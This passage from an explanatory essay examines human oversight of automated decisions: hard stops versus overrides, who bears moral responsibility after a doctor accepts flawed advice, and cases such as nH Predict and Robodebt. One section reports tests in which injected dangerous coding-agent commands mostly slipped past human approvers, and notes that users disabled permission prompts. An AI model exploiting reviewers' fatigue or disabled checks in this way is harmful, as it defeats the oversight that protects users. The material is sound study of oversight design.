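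The 2.31% may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same data to pick the best of many settings and to calculate the figure. No group in the experiment saw the shortlist but was free to ignore it, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from requiring people to choose from it. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game.

Designers would also have to find the right value of *ε* for each task. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the average result changes smoothly as *ε* changes. A search can therefore test a few widely spaced values, discard the ranges that do badly and look more closely at the rest. One run of their search used 30,000 games from their existing data. A hospital would have to run its search on patients, and some would be treated under settings that turned out to be poor.

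The method suits tasks with many options of similar value, unlike the chest-pain decision. The expected losses given earlier (0.1 for waiting, 0.9 for a night in hospital and 2.0 for going home) become rescaled scores of 1, 0.58 and 0. With *ε* at 0.1, the doctor would see only "wait for the second test", which amounts to a hard stop.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents that write and run computer code raise the same problem many times an hour. Developers often make the agent ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users of one such agent approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be sensible, since most commands are harmless. The same users do reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

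A better test is to include a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and worked equally well early and late in a session.

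The testers caught six commands that the automated check missed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, so human approval added less than one percentage point. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no work of their own to lose. The automated check also makes mistakes, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Many users had already stopped reading each request. About half had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Like the train drivers who reset the brake, these users had bypassed a safeguard that interrupted them too often.

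Another solution is a *sandbox*, a closed environment that keeps the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, so the user has less reason to approve each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure every new capability.

### When a block is worth its cost

Whether a block does more good than harm depends on how often the people it stops are wrong. Suppose software blocks 1,000 actions, of which 900 are errors and 100 are justified. Blocking an error prevents 10 units of harm, and blocking a justified action causes 50. The software then prevents 9,000 units of harm and causes 5,000, for a net benefit of 4,000. If only 300 of the actions are errors, it prevents 3,000 and causes 35,000, for a net harm of 32,000.

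By the same threshold model, the block is worthwhile when the share of errors exceeds *J*/(*E* + *J*), where *E* is the loss from an error and *J* is the loss from blocking a justified action. Here the threshold is 50/60, so the block is worthwhile only if at least 834 of the 1,000 actions are errors.

The Pennsylvania trial allows a very rough estimate of this kind. The alert raised the rate of abandoned orders by about 44 percentage points. If the increase was the same for patients as for orders, the alert kept about 23 of the 52 patients from taking both drugs and delayed treatment for four. In that case, the alert did more good than harm only if a delay was less than about six times as bad as taking both drugs. Strom and Schinnar say nobody can tell which was worse without checking the records of the patients who did take both. Since many of those patients would presumably not have bled,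 the board's decision looks reasonable.

The alternative to a hard stop is usually a weaker safeguard, which catches fewer errors but also blocks fewer justified actions. The table shows the net gain for 1,000 actions, using invented rates. In this example, requiring a stated reason prevents 60% of errors and 10% of justified actions, while a simple warning prevents 10% of errors and 1% of justified actions.

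| Errors among 1,000 actions | Hard stop | Override with a stated reason | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, costing 10 each | 4,000 | 4,900 | 850 |
| 300, costing 10 each | −32,000 | −1,700 | −50 |
| 300, costing 20 each | −29,000 | 100 | 250 |
| 900, costing 100 each | 85,000 | 53,500 | 8,950 |

A hard stop is best in the last row, where errors are common and do great harm, as when a train approaches a red signal. In the first row, a hard stop is worthwhile, but allowing an override is better because a tenth of the people a hard stop blocks are right, and blocking them does a lot of harm. The hard stop would be better if the harm from each error exceeded 12.5. A warning is best in the third row, where most people are right and a stronger safeguard would do about as much harm as good. In the second row, it is best to have no safeguard.

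The table leaves out how one warning affects the next. The agent testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. A warning that gains 250 on its own could therefore still do harm if it made people pay less attention to more important warnings. People can also start giving reasons out of habit, especially if the software accepts any text.

With the same invented rates, if blocking the chest-pain discharge only makes patients wait two hours for an accurate test, the block is better than allowing an override when more than about 11% of the blocked discharges are errors. If the block forces a night in hospital, the threshold is about 67%. The hospital could reasonably make the two-hour wait compulsory but let doctors refuse the overnight stay if they give a reason.

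The hospital won't know at first how many of the discharges are errors. It could start by allowing overrides, recording each doctor's reason and checking what happened to the patient. If the reasons seldom hold up, it can remove the override. If a sound reason keeps recurring, the hospital can make it an exception to the rule, as the Pennsylvania researchers could have done for patients who urgently needed warfarin.

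## Who is morally responsible after an informed acceptance

Suppose the man with chest pain dies at home that night. The doctor had read "10%, second test missing" and discharged him anyway, so this was an informed acceptance. Who is responsible for his death depends partly on what "responsible" means.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. People who call the driver responsible could mean any of four things:

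- *He caused the harm.* This is true, because his lorry hit the child.
- *He is blameworthy*, meaning that he deserves criticism for what he did. This is false, because he did nothing wrong.
- *He is answerable*, meaning that he owes others an account of what he did and why. Kiener thinks he owes this to the child's parents.
- *He owes compensation.* His insurer might pay it instead, although the insurer neither caused the harm nor did anything wrong.

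A person can also be blameworthy without causing harm. If the man with chest pain had woken up well, the doctor would have made the same poor decision without causing a death. Philosophers disagree about whether the death makes the doctor more blameworthy, a problem they call moral luck.

Answerability is the most disputed of the four. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm they caused if they had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they fulfilled that duty. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which would mean the lorry driver isn't answerable. Kiener replies that it would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, though he may only need to say that he did his best and couldn't have prevented the death.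 Kiener doesn't present this argument as conclusive, but it fits how most people would expect the driver to behave.

### Control and knowledge

In the traditional view described in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. One example is a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would blame the technician, who could neither see the hole nor react in time.

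The knowledge condition has to include what people ought to have known. Otherwise, a doctor could escape blame by never looking at the display. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this to weak automation bias, in which the user never consults readily available evidence. They regard it as negligence in high-stakes work, because the user's role requires more care.

The chest-pain doctor had control, since he could have kept the man in or waited for the second test. He also knew the risk and that a test was missing. He apparently didn't know that 10% was about twice the 4.8% threshold for keeping the man in hospital. That might excuse a layperson, but emergency doctors regularly decide whom to send home. He didn't need to work out the exact threshold to see that a one-in-ten chance of a heart attack was too high when a two-hour wait could settle the question. Unless something else interfered with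 his judgment, he seems blameworthy.

### The case for holding the user responsible

Matthias describes how responsibility normally passes from a machine's maker to its user. The user learns from the operating manual what the machine will do, and can therefore predict and control it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

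On this view, the display gave the doctor what a manual gives a user. It showed an accurate estimate of the risk and what was missing. Nobody forced him to discharge the man, and he was a trained professional whose job was to make this decision. If we say he couldn't be expected to handle a percentage, we treat him as incompetent, and it becomes hard to explain why he should be discharging patients at all.

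Incentives also support this view. If honest disclosure did nothing to reduce designers' responsibility, they would have less reason to state their systems' uncertainty. If doctors could pass the blame to designers, they would have less reason to read the display carefully.

These arguments show that the doctor is responsible, but not that nobody else is. Suppose a candle maker knew that one buyer in a thousand set fire to the curtains, and that a glass holder costing a few pence would prevent most of the fires. Each fire might still be the buyer's fault, but the maker would deserve criticism for leaving out the holder. Printing "keep away from curtains" on the box wouldn't be an adequate defence if the maker knew the warning didn't work.

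### The case for holding the designer and the hospital responsible

Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a displayed risk of 10% and a test outstanding, and its doctors send 300 of them home. About 30 of those 300 will be having heart attacks. Each discharge is an informed doctor's free choice, and the hospital can't predict which doctor will discharge which patient. But after the first year it can predict roughly how many heart attacks its doctors will miss.

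If the hospital has a duty to protect its patients, it doesn't meet that duty by giving a disclosure it knows to be ineffective. Designers and hospitals also have good reason to expect people to accept the advice. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, and many British train drivers cancelled warnings automatically.

However, being able to foresee a harm isn't enough to make someone responsible for it. Carmakers can predict that some of their customers will drive drunk, but we mostly blame the drivers. Responsibility also depends on whether the maker or the hospital could have prevented the harm without taking on an unreasonable burden or wronging anyone else. The hospital could have made patients wait two hours for a test, which is a small burden, and the designer could have shown the threshold beside the percentage, which is an even smaller one. The case against the hospital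 would be weaker if its only alternative had been to admit every patient overnight.

Blaming only the user can also conceal other people's mistakes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

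One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

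Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The cockpit controls also gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing. Elish points out that certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

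Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Its software wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians had no way to detect the fault, and partly because investigators had already traced it by the time the accidents became public.

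The chest-pain doctor isn't clearly a moral crumple zone, because he had accurate information and full control over the discharge, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish also describes how the public and the press assign blame, so her examples don't establish how much blame each person deserves. But they do give the family a reason to be suspicious if the hospital's inquiry concludes that the cause was "doctor error".

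### When nobody seems to blame

Matthias argues that nobody is to blame for what some machines do. If a machine keeps learning after it is sold, neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Suppose a lift that has changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept the gap.

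The discharge doesn't fit this description, because the adviser did what its designer intended and the mistake was the doctor's. A closer match would be an adviser that updates itself overnight and starts to show 2% for patients whose risk is 10%. If the designer had tested it properly, the hospital had monitored it and the doctor had no reason to doubt it, the man could die without anyone being to blame. But his family could still ask why the hospital chose a system that rewrites itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable for that decision if the system unlawfully kills civilians.

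They also argue that there are four gaps, with different causes, and that machine learning is only one of those causes. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Gap | What is missing | In the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The doctor can't tell the family how the system reached 10% |
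| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A public hospital can't say who decided what the display shows |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | The designer leaves misreadings to the hospital, which leaves them to the designer |

Bureaucracies produced such gaps long before AI, through what philosophers call the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The designer may have left out the threshold to avoid encouraging blind obedience. The hospital may have bought the system because it was accurate, without any evidence that doctors misread it. The doctor may have relied on training that told him to treat the display as background information. These could all be real excuses. More often, though, each person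 is probably somewhat at fault, and the difficulty is finding out who did what. That is a serious problem for the family, but it doesn't mean that nobody was at fault.

Some critics accept that gaps exist but deny that they matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the version by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. They argue that society accepts occasional bridge collapses when everyone took reasonable precautions, and that it can accept AI failures too if the technology reduces overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care in designing and using AI, so the comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute. They also worry that "technically feasible" leaves engineers to decide how much risk the public should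 bear. The 4.8% threshold illustrates this worry because it depends on how bad a missed heart attack is, which engineers have no special knowledge of.

Other critics think the problem lies in people's ideas about responsibility. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) makes this argument in general terms. Giubilini suggests in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that talk of gaps in medicine reveals obligations that health professionals have whether or not they use AI. That fits the chest-pain case, because the doctor's duty to wait for an important test existed before any designer offered him a percentage.

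Kiener goes further and argues that AI produces too much responsibility, not too little. Engineers, testers, regulators and users all contribute to an accident and had some duty to guard against it, so they must all answer for it. This is convincing about answerability, but a person can be answerable without being to blame. Kiener's lorry driver, for example, must explain himself but deserves no criticism. So Kiener and Matthias could both be right about the self-updating adviser. Many people would then owe the family an explanation, though none of them would be to blame.

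Nyholm and Lang accept that opaque medical AI creates responsibility gaps. They propose that the people and organisations involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they aren't strictly to blame for. For example, a hospital could promise in advance to investigate every missed heart attack and explain it to the family. The proposal works best when the volunteer is powerful. A junior doctor who takes on responsibility because her managers expect it becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for failures she had little control over.

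### Meaningful human control

Another response is to design systems so that gaps are less likely to arise. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but not on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first observe that being in the loop isn't enough, because someone who just presses a button when a light comes on is also in the loop. Making a real difference to the outcome isn't enough either if the person can't understand the system or respond properly in the circumstances.

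They set two conditions, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later apply to AI in general. *Tracking* requires the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. *Tracing* requires that, for each important action, at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can and can't do, knows that others may legitimately hold them responsible, and can fulfil that role.

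A hospital could test tracking by asking whether the decision would change if the facts of the case were different. Would the doctor have kept the man in if the display had said 30%, or if the man had said he was frightened and wanted to wait? If the doctor would have sent him home regardless, the arrangement wasn't tracking those reasons. It probably failed to track the man's wishes anyway, because nobody asked him what he wanted.

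Tracing is harder to assess. The doctor understood the display but not the threshold. The designer may have understood the threshold but didn't know how tired or busy the doctor would be. Perhaps nobody in the chain knew enough. The hospital could fix this by making a senior doctor responsible for how staff use the system and giving her the time and authority to change it. If it gave her only the title, she would be a scapegoat for failures she couldn't prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition guards against this because it requires the ability to fulfil the role as well as knowledge of it.

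These conditions are better for preventing gaps in responsibility than for dividing blame afterwards. If the tracing condition isn't met and a patient dies, the family can't tell from that alone whom to blame, but they have a reason to ask who put the system into use anyway.

### When deferring to a machine is wrong

The chest-pain doctor didn't defer to the system, but many users do, and their blame depends on whether they had good reason to. Jovchevski and colleagues think strong automation bias, in which a user follows the system despite knowing of evidence against it, interferes with the user's agency. Their argument about the radiologist who discharges a patient against his own judgment is mainly about consistency, and they add another about institutions.

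A hospital can gradually teach its staff that they aren't entitled to decide. For example, it might require a long written justification for overriding the system but none for agreeing with it. Disagreement then becomes slow and risky, and doctors who seldom disagree lose practice in judging for themselves. Eventually they may stop believing that their judgment counts. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a related pressure from NarxCare, an American system that assesses patients' risk from prescription drugs. Doctors who prescribe against its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers". They may defer to protect their careers even if they don't trust the system, which Jovchevski and colleagues don't count as automation bias.

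This argument counts against deference, but it may also excuse the user who defers. If a hospital has worn down its doctors' independence, the doctors have less of the control that blame requires, and the hospital is more to blame. A doctor who defers because checking is tedious has no such excuse.

The natural reply is that deferring to a better judge is reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a system is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Only the system is right in 18% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 8%, so when they disagree, the system is right 69% of the time (18/26). A doctor who knew only this would serve patients best by deferring, even when he felt fairly sure of himself.

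Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system is much more reliable than people at a task they can't check. But they describe a loan officer who thinks a small-business applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. The system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its data include too few people with irregular "gig" income like this applicant's, but defers because the system is usually right. If the officer is right 80% of the time about such applicants and the system only 60%, the system is right in just 27% of their disagreements (12 in every 44). So the officer is wrong to rely on the system's general record when he has better evidence about this kind of case. His low confidence doesn't excuse him, because he knew about the flaw in the data.

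People do sometimes defer in this way. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants judged whether another player would cooperate in a game of trust. Among those who thought the player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. By contrast, in the experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled doctors about as much whichever source they thought it came from.

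Good reasons for deferring can therefore remove blame. If the adviser had wrongly shown 2%, and the doctor had examined the man and found nothing to contradict that figure, the doctor would have contributed to the death but with a good excuse. He had no such excuse for his actual decision, because the display gave him a reason to keep the man in.

### Blame is not a fixed sum

The arguments for blaming the user and for blaming the designer or hospital conflict only if there is a limited amount of blame to divide. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each assassin is fully responsible for the death, even though the other is too.

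In the chest-pain case, the discharge went through only because the doctor ordered it and the hospital's software didn't stop it. Philosophers call this joint causation, and they disagree about whether people who jointly cause an outcome are less responsible than people who cause it alone. Kiener argues that the answer depends on one's theory of causation. But even if joint causation reduces responsibility, the fact that someone else was also at fault doesn't make the doctor less to blame.

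Suppose two hospitals use the same AI adviser, and two equally able doctors, one at each hospital, make the same discharge decision for the same reasons. Managers at the first hospital had rejected a cheap block on such discharges, while at the second no such block was technically possible. The doctors are equally to blame because they knew the same things and had the same choices. The managers at the first hospital are also to blame, but this does not reduce the blame of the doctor there.

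Other people's actions can reduce a doctor's blame, but only by changing what he knows or controls. If managers give him too little time, he is less to blame because he has less control. He would have the same excuse if he were short of time because a flu outbreak had filled the department and nobody was at fault.

Compensation, unlike blame, normally has a limit. If the hospital pays the whole of the family's £500,000 loss, the designer owes the family nothing for it. People may talk about "shares" of blame because they are used to dividing compensation. Courts divide the payment by legal rules, and a party that pays less may still deserve as much blame.

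If blaming one person doesn't reduce another's blame, then blaming the designer doesn't treat the doctor as incompetent. We can hold the doctor to the standards of his profession and still criticise a designer who knew that doctors misread the display.

### The patient's claim

People can waive only their own claims. If the doctor accepted the risk, perhaps by clicking a box saying that he understood the system's limits, the designer might use that as a defense against the doctor's claims, but not against anyone else's. Similarly, if a friend agrees to let me drive her car dangerously, she may lose her right to complain about damage to the car, but a pedestrian I hit can still complain about his injuries.

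The doctor's acceptance could waive his own complaint against the designer, such as that the system misled him, but not the patient's claim to reasonable care. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, start from the principle that healthcare decisions belong to patients and that clinicians help them decide. They also warn about vendors that sell a product as "decision support" when it is too complex for a doctor to assess in the time available. A doctor who adopts output he can't assess has in effect let the system decide, which they call *decision substitution* and say makes responsibility hard to assign. Disclosure to the doctor doesn't solve that problem, because he may still be unable to evaluate the advice and the patient may never hear about the disclosure.

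If the doctor had told the patient about the 10% risk, the missing test and the option of waiting, and the patient had understood and left anyway, he would have accepted that risk and could hardly complain later that the hospital had let him take it. He still wouldn't have accepted risks that nobody mentioned, such as a laboratory mixing up his blood sample.

### The heart-attack case in four versions

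In the first version, the doctor has plenty of time. The display shows 10% beside the 4.8% threshold and lists the two-hour wait as an option. He reads it all and discharges the man without any private reason for doing so. He had control and knowledge, so he is clearly to blame. Disputing the ratio of 20 behind the threshold wouldn't help him, because the case for the two-hour wait hardly depends on it. The designer did nearly everything possible through disclosure. The hospital's responsibility depends on how many such discharges its records show. It had little warning if this is the first, but if it is the thirtieth, the hospital knew that its doctors were ignoring a clear display and could have required the wait.

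In the second case, the hospital gives the doctor two minutes per patient. Whether this excuses him depends on how long the safe choice takes. If ordering the second test is as quick as ordering a discharge, he had time to do the right thing, and the pressure is a weak excuse. In a crowded department, though, keeping the man may mean finding him a chair, briefing a nurse and returning for the result while other patients wait, some of whom may also be having heart attacks. Discharging the man might then be a reasonable trade-off, or a mistake that most good doctors would make at that speed. Most of the blame would belong to whoever set the pace, if they knew it was dangerous and could have changed it.

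Jovchevski and colleagues support this conclusion, because they don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They discuss reports that Israeli military analysts approved targets suggested by an AI system after only a few seconds' scrutiny. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, automation bias can't explain the resulting wrongful killings, which were instead examples of "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. The doctor in this version is also the most likely of the four users to become a moral crumple zone, because his name is on the discharge order and the manager's isn't. He may still bear some blame for earlier choices, for instance if he knew for months that the pace was dangerous and never reported it.

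In the third case, the main screen shows only "heart attack unlikely", and the 10% and the missing test appear on a second screen. If the doctor never opens it, his acceptance isn't informed, whatever the designer disclosed. Whether he is to blame depends on how accessible the evidence was. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the right expertise could recognise its significance with a proper effort, and as inaccessible if reaching it would be an unreasonable burden. One click on a quiet shift takes little effort, so skipping it would be negligent. If the doctor had to log in to another system and search several menus, he would have a good excuse.

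The designer can be to blame in either situation. Suppose the designer knows from the system's logs that doctors open the second screen, where the warning appears, for only one patient in 20, and that moving the warning to the main screen would take almost no work. The designer's poor layout and the doctor's failure to click could both be serious faults, and neither would excuse the other. At Three Mile Island, too, the automated system had information about the cooling water that the control room didn't show directly to the operators.

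In the fourth case, the man is at home without a doctor. He enters his symptoms and an early test result into an app, and reads that he has a 10% chance of a heart attack and needs another blood test. He decides to stay at home. The argument for holding the user responsible is strongest here in one respect, because he is risking his own life and can waive his own claim. If he understood the message and stayed because he cared more about something else, the designer hasn't wronged him. Nobody would then be to blame for his death, but that wouldn't mean anyone had escaped blame they deserved.

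It is much less certain that he had the knowledge. A doctor ought to know that 10% is a high risk of a heart attack, but a layperson may reasonably read it as good news, particularly if he is frightened and hoping for some. He may not know that a hospital could settle the question in two hours, and nobody else will see the message and correct him. So the designer has to do more for this user than for a doctor. The app should first state plainly that he needs to go to hospital now and why, and then show the percentage. If the designer showed only the number, knowing that many people would find it reassuring, the man's decision to stay at home would not excuse the designer. Before release, the designer could test the message by showing it to a few hundred people and asking what they would do next.

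## What the deploying organisation controls

In the second version of the heart-attack case, the doctor had two minutes per patient because the hospital set that pace. Operators also choose who reviews the system's advice, how much training those reviewers get, what managers measure, and whether anyone can reject the advice without getting into trouble. These choices often determine whether human review can work at all. A dispute over American health insurance is one example.

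### The one per cent target

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, for private insurance plans that replace the government's Medicare cover. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar people in a database of six million and predicts how many days they will need in a nursing home. Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, a collection of their reporting for the health news site STAT, describe internal documents that set naviHealth's case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction in 2022. In 2023, the target was less than 1%.

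The target applied to the total number of days for a group of patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. A case manager who wanted five extra days for one patient would have needed to save four on the others. Patients who soon went back to hospital counted too, so a failed recovery could apparently help a manager meet the target.

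A target like this can make sense for a whole company, because the total should be close to the prediction if the algorithm is right on average. It makes much less sense for one employee. Suppose the average stay is 17 days, as predicted, but individual stays typically vary by six days either way. By luck alone, a case manager with 48 patients a month would exceed the 1% limit in about four months out of ten, while the average across 10,000 patients would almost never exceed it.

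One case manager told Ross and Herman about having 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 60 to 90 minutes per patient for records, meetings and phone calls. Another, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload.

Case managers at naviHealth ran the algorithm, gathered the records and made a recommendation, and a doctor then made the final decision on whether to stop paying. So there was a human in the loop, but the doctor worked from a file prepared by someone who had a reason not to ask for more days.

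UnitedHealth disputes much of this account, and the claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Who or what supports it | UnitedHealth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 target was less than 1% | Internal documents | It was one of several measures and didn't apply to individual patients' care |
| Staff who missed it risked dismissal | Former employees | Reviews cover many factors |
| The algorithm replaced doctors' decisions | Patients suing the company | False: medical directors decide, using Medicare's criteria |
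| Over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal | Patients suing the company | Denied |

Even if the 90% figure is true, it doesn't show that most denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among denials that weren't appealed could be much lower. UnitedHealth, unlike the patients, could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of them.

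The patients, and the estates of some who had died, sued in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) threw out five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. At that stage the court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether they were.

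The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend this care. It also required documents from the company's AI Review Board about oversight of nH Predict. The order deferred the central question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

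In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other customers. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) later told both sides to propose changes to the timetable.

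### Robodebt

An official inquiry in Australia has reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government removed most of the human checking from its decisions. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme claimed back welfare payments that people had supposedly received in error. It used fixed rules and data matching, not AI. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), it compared people's fortnightly welfare records with annual income data from the tax office.

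The scheme spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. They truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the averaging assigned them an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so they appeared to have been overpaid. They then had to prove the debt was wrong.

Staff used to investigate such mismatches before the government demanded money. At its peak in 2017, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. Checking each notice for an hour would have taken 500 full-time staff, so the promised savings depended on skipping these checks. In total, the scheme claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people. After refunds and other costs, the government lost A$565 million, a figure the Greens attribute to the inquiry.

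The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's finding that the automation was "extremely rigid" and couldn't depart from its rules whatever the data showed. The Commission wanted such systems to have "human agency" at their centre. It also wanted people to have a clear way to challenge decisions, and the rules to be published so that independent experts could examine them.

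Human review alone would have solved only part of the problem with Robodebt. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", and a person with time to read payslips would have spotted many false debts. But the averaging method was itself unlawful, and a reviewer whose managers told her to apply it would have approved the same debts. BTW Media points out that some versions of the scheme involved staff more. Reviewers also needed the authority to say that the method was wrong, and managers who would then stop the scheme.

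### Rare errors and fading skills

Reviewers are also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in crowded images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a similar effect in radiologists. They missed 12% of cancers when half the images showed cancer, but 30% of those that the researchers had slipped into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

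This is partly because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. But even a rational reviewer would let more errors through when errors are rare. Suppose a second doctor checks discharges and notices something odd that is ten times as common in bad discharges as in good ones. If half of all discharges were bad, the chance that this one was bad would be 91%. If only one in 400 were bad, it would be about 2.4%. If a missed error did 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, she would be right to approve the discharge in the second case, even though she would sometimes miss a real error by doing so.

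These studies had people search images, and an error in a probability may be harder or easier to notice than something in an image. But the studies still give operators another reason not to expect reviewers to catch the same share of errors in ordinary work as in a trial.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths when doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they still did without AI.

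This is the kind of decline Bainbridge predicted for people who mostly watch a machine, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. The researchers compared two periods, and the patients may have differed between them. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed as well.

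An operator can guard against both possibilities by having doctors work without the AI on some days and tracking their results. The operator also needs doctors who can work without the AI if it fails.

### What only the operator can see

Suppose the chest-pain adviser gives a group of patients a 10% risk of heart attack, but their true risk has risen to 16%, perhaps because the laboratory has changed its troponin test. A doctor who sees 20 such patients a year would expect two heart attacks and see about three, a difference he couldn't distinguish from bad luck. A hospital with 1,000 such patients would expect 100 and see about 160, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 20. Most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't report a far larger failure, so hospitals shouldn't rely on doctors to report this one.

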